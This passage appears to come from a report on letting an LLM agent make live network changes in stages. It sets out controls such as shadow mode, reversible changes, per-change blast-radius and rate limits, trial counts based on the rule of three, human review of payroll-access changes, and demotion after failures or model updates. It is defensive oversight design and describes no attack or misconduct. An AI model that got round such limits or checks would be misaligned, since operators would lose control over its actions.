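An operator can give a model authority in levels. Bilal and colleagues propose an "assurance contract" for each level, which specifies which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must collect, which independent checks it must pass and how many actions it may take. The contract also sets out how to introduce and undo changes, and what records to keep. This proposal is drawn from their survey, and no one has shown that it works for LLM agents on live networks.

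The safest way to begin is **shadow mode**, in which the model receives the same requests as the engineers and proposes changes, but only the engineers' changes go live. This produces trials on the operator's own network at almost no risk. The two proposals may differ and still both be correct, so a verifier should compare their effects instead of their text. Shadow mode is less useful for long tasks, because the model doesn't receive the network's responses to its own commands. An emulator can supply some of those responses.

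Another approach is to start with changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving traffic off one of two links that both have spare capacity. This lets the operator observe the model's actions under real conditions. But reversing a change doesn't always undo its effects, as when an access list exposes data for an hour. Success with easy changes also provides little evidence about difficult ones, so the operator needs new evidence for each type of change.

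Operators can also limit how much of the network any one change can affect, which is especially valuable when evidence is scarce. If no change can reach more than 1% of offices, the worst outage in the earlier example affects 10 offices instead of 1,000. An operator who wanted the same reduction in expected harm from a lower failure rate would have to cut the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million clean trials to demonstrate.

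The limit has to cover a change's effects as well as the number of devices it touches. Changing the routing metric on one router can move traffic across the whole network, so before the change goes live, a verifier should calculate which traffic it would affect. The operator also needs a limit on changes per hour, or the model could repeat a small mistake at every office in turn.

These methods work best together. Suppose an operator makes 20 routine access-list changes a day. Software limits each change to one office and restores the old configuration after ten minutes unless tests confirm that the office is online. A bad change can then cause at most ten office-minutes of downtime. If the operator accepts 60 office-minutes a month, it can tolerate 6 bad changes out of about 600, a failure rate of 1%. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would be enough, whereas without the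 limits the operator might need millions. Shadow mode could provide the 300 trials in 15 days.

This calculation covers only downtime, so any change that could open access to payroll should still go to a person, however good the model's record is. The operator should also set the number of trials in advance, because a model that gets enough attempts will eventually have a clean run by luck.

The operator should also decide beforehand when to reduce the model's authority. In this example, the model could return to shadow mode after a seventh bad change in a month, or after any change that affected more than one office. It should also return to shadow mode after every model update and stay there until the new version has completed its own 300 clean trials.
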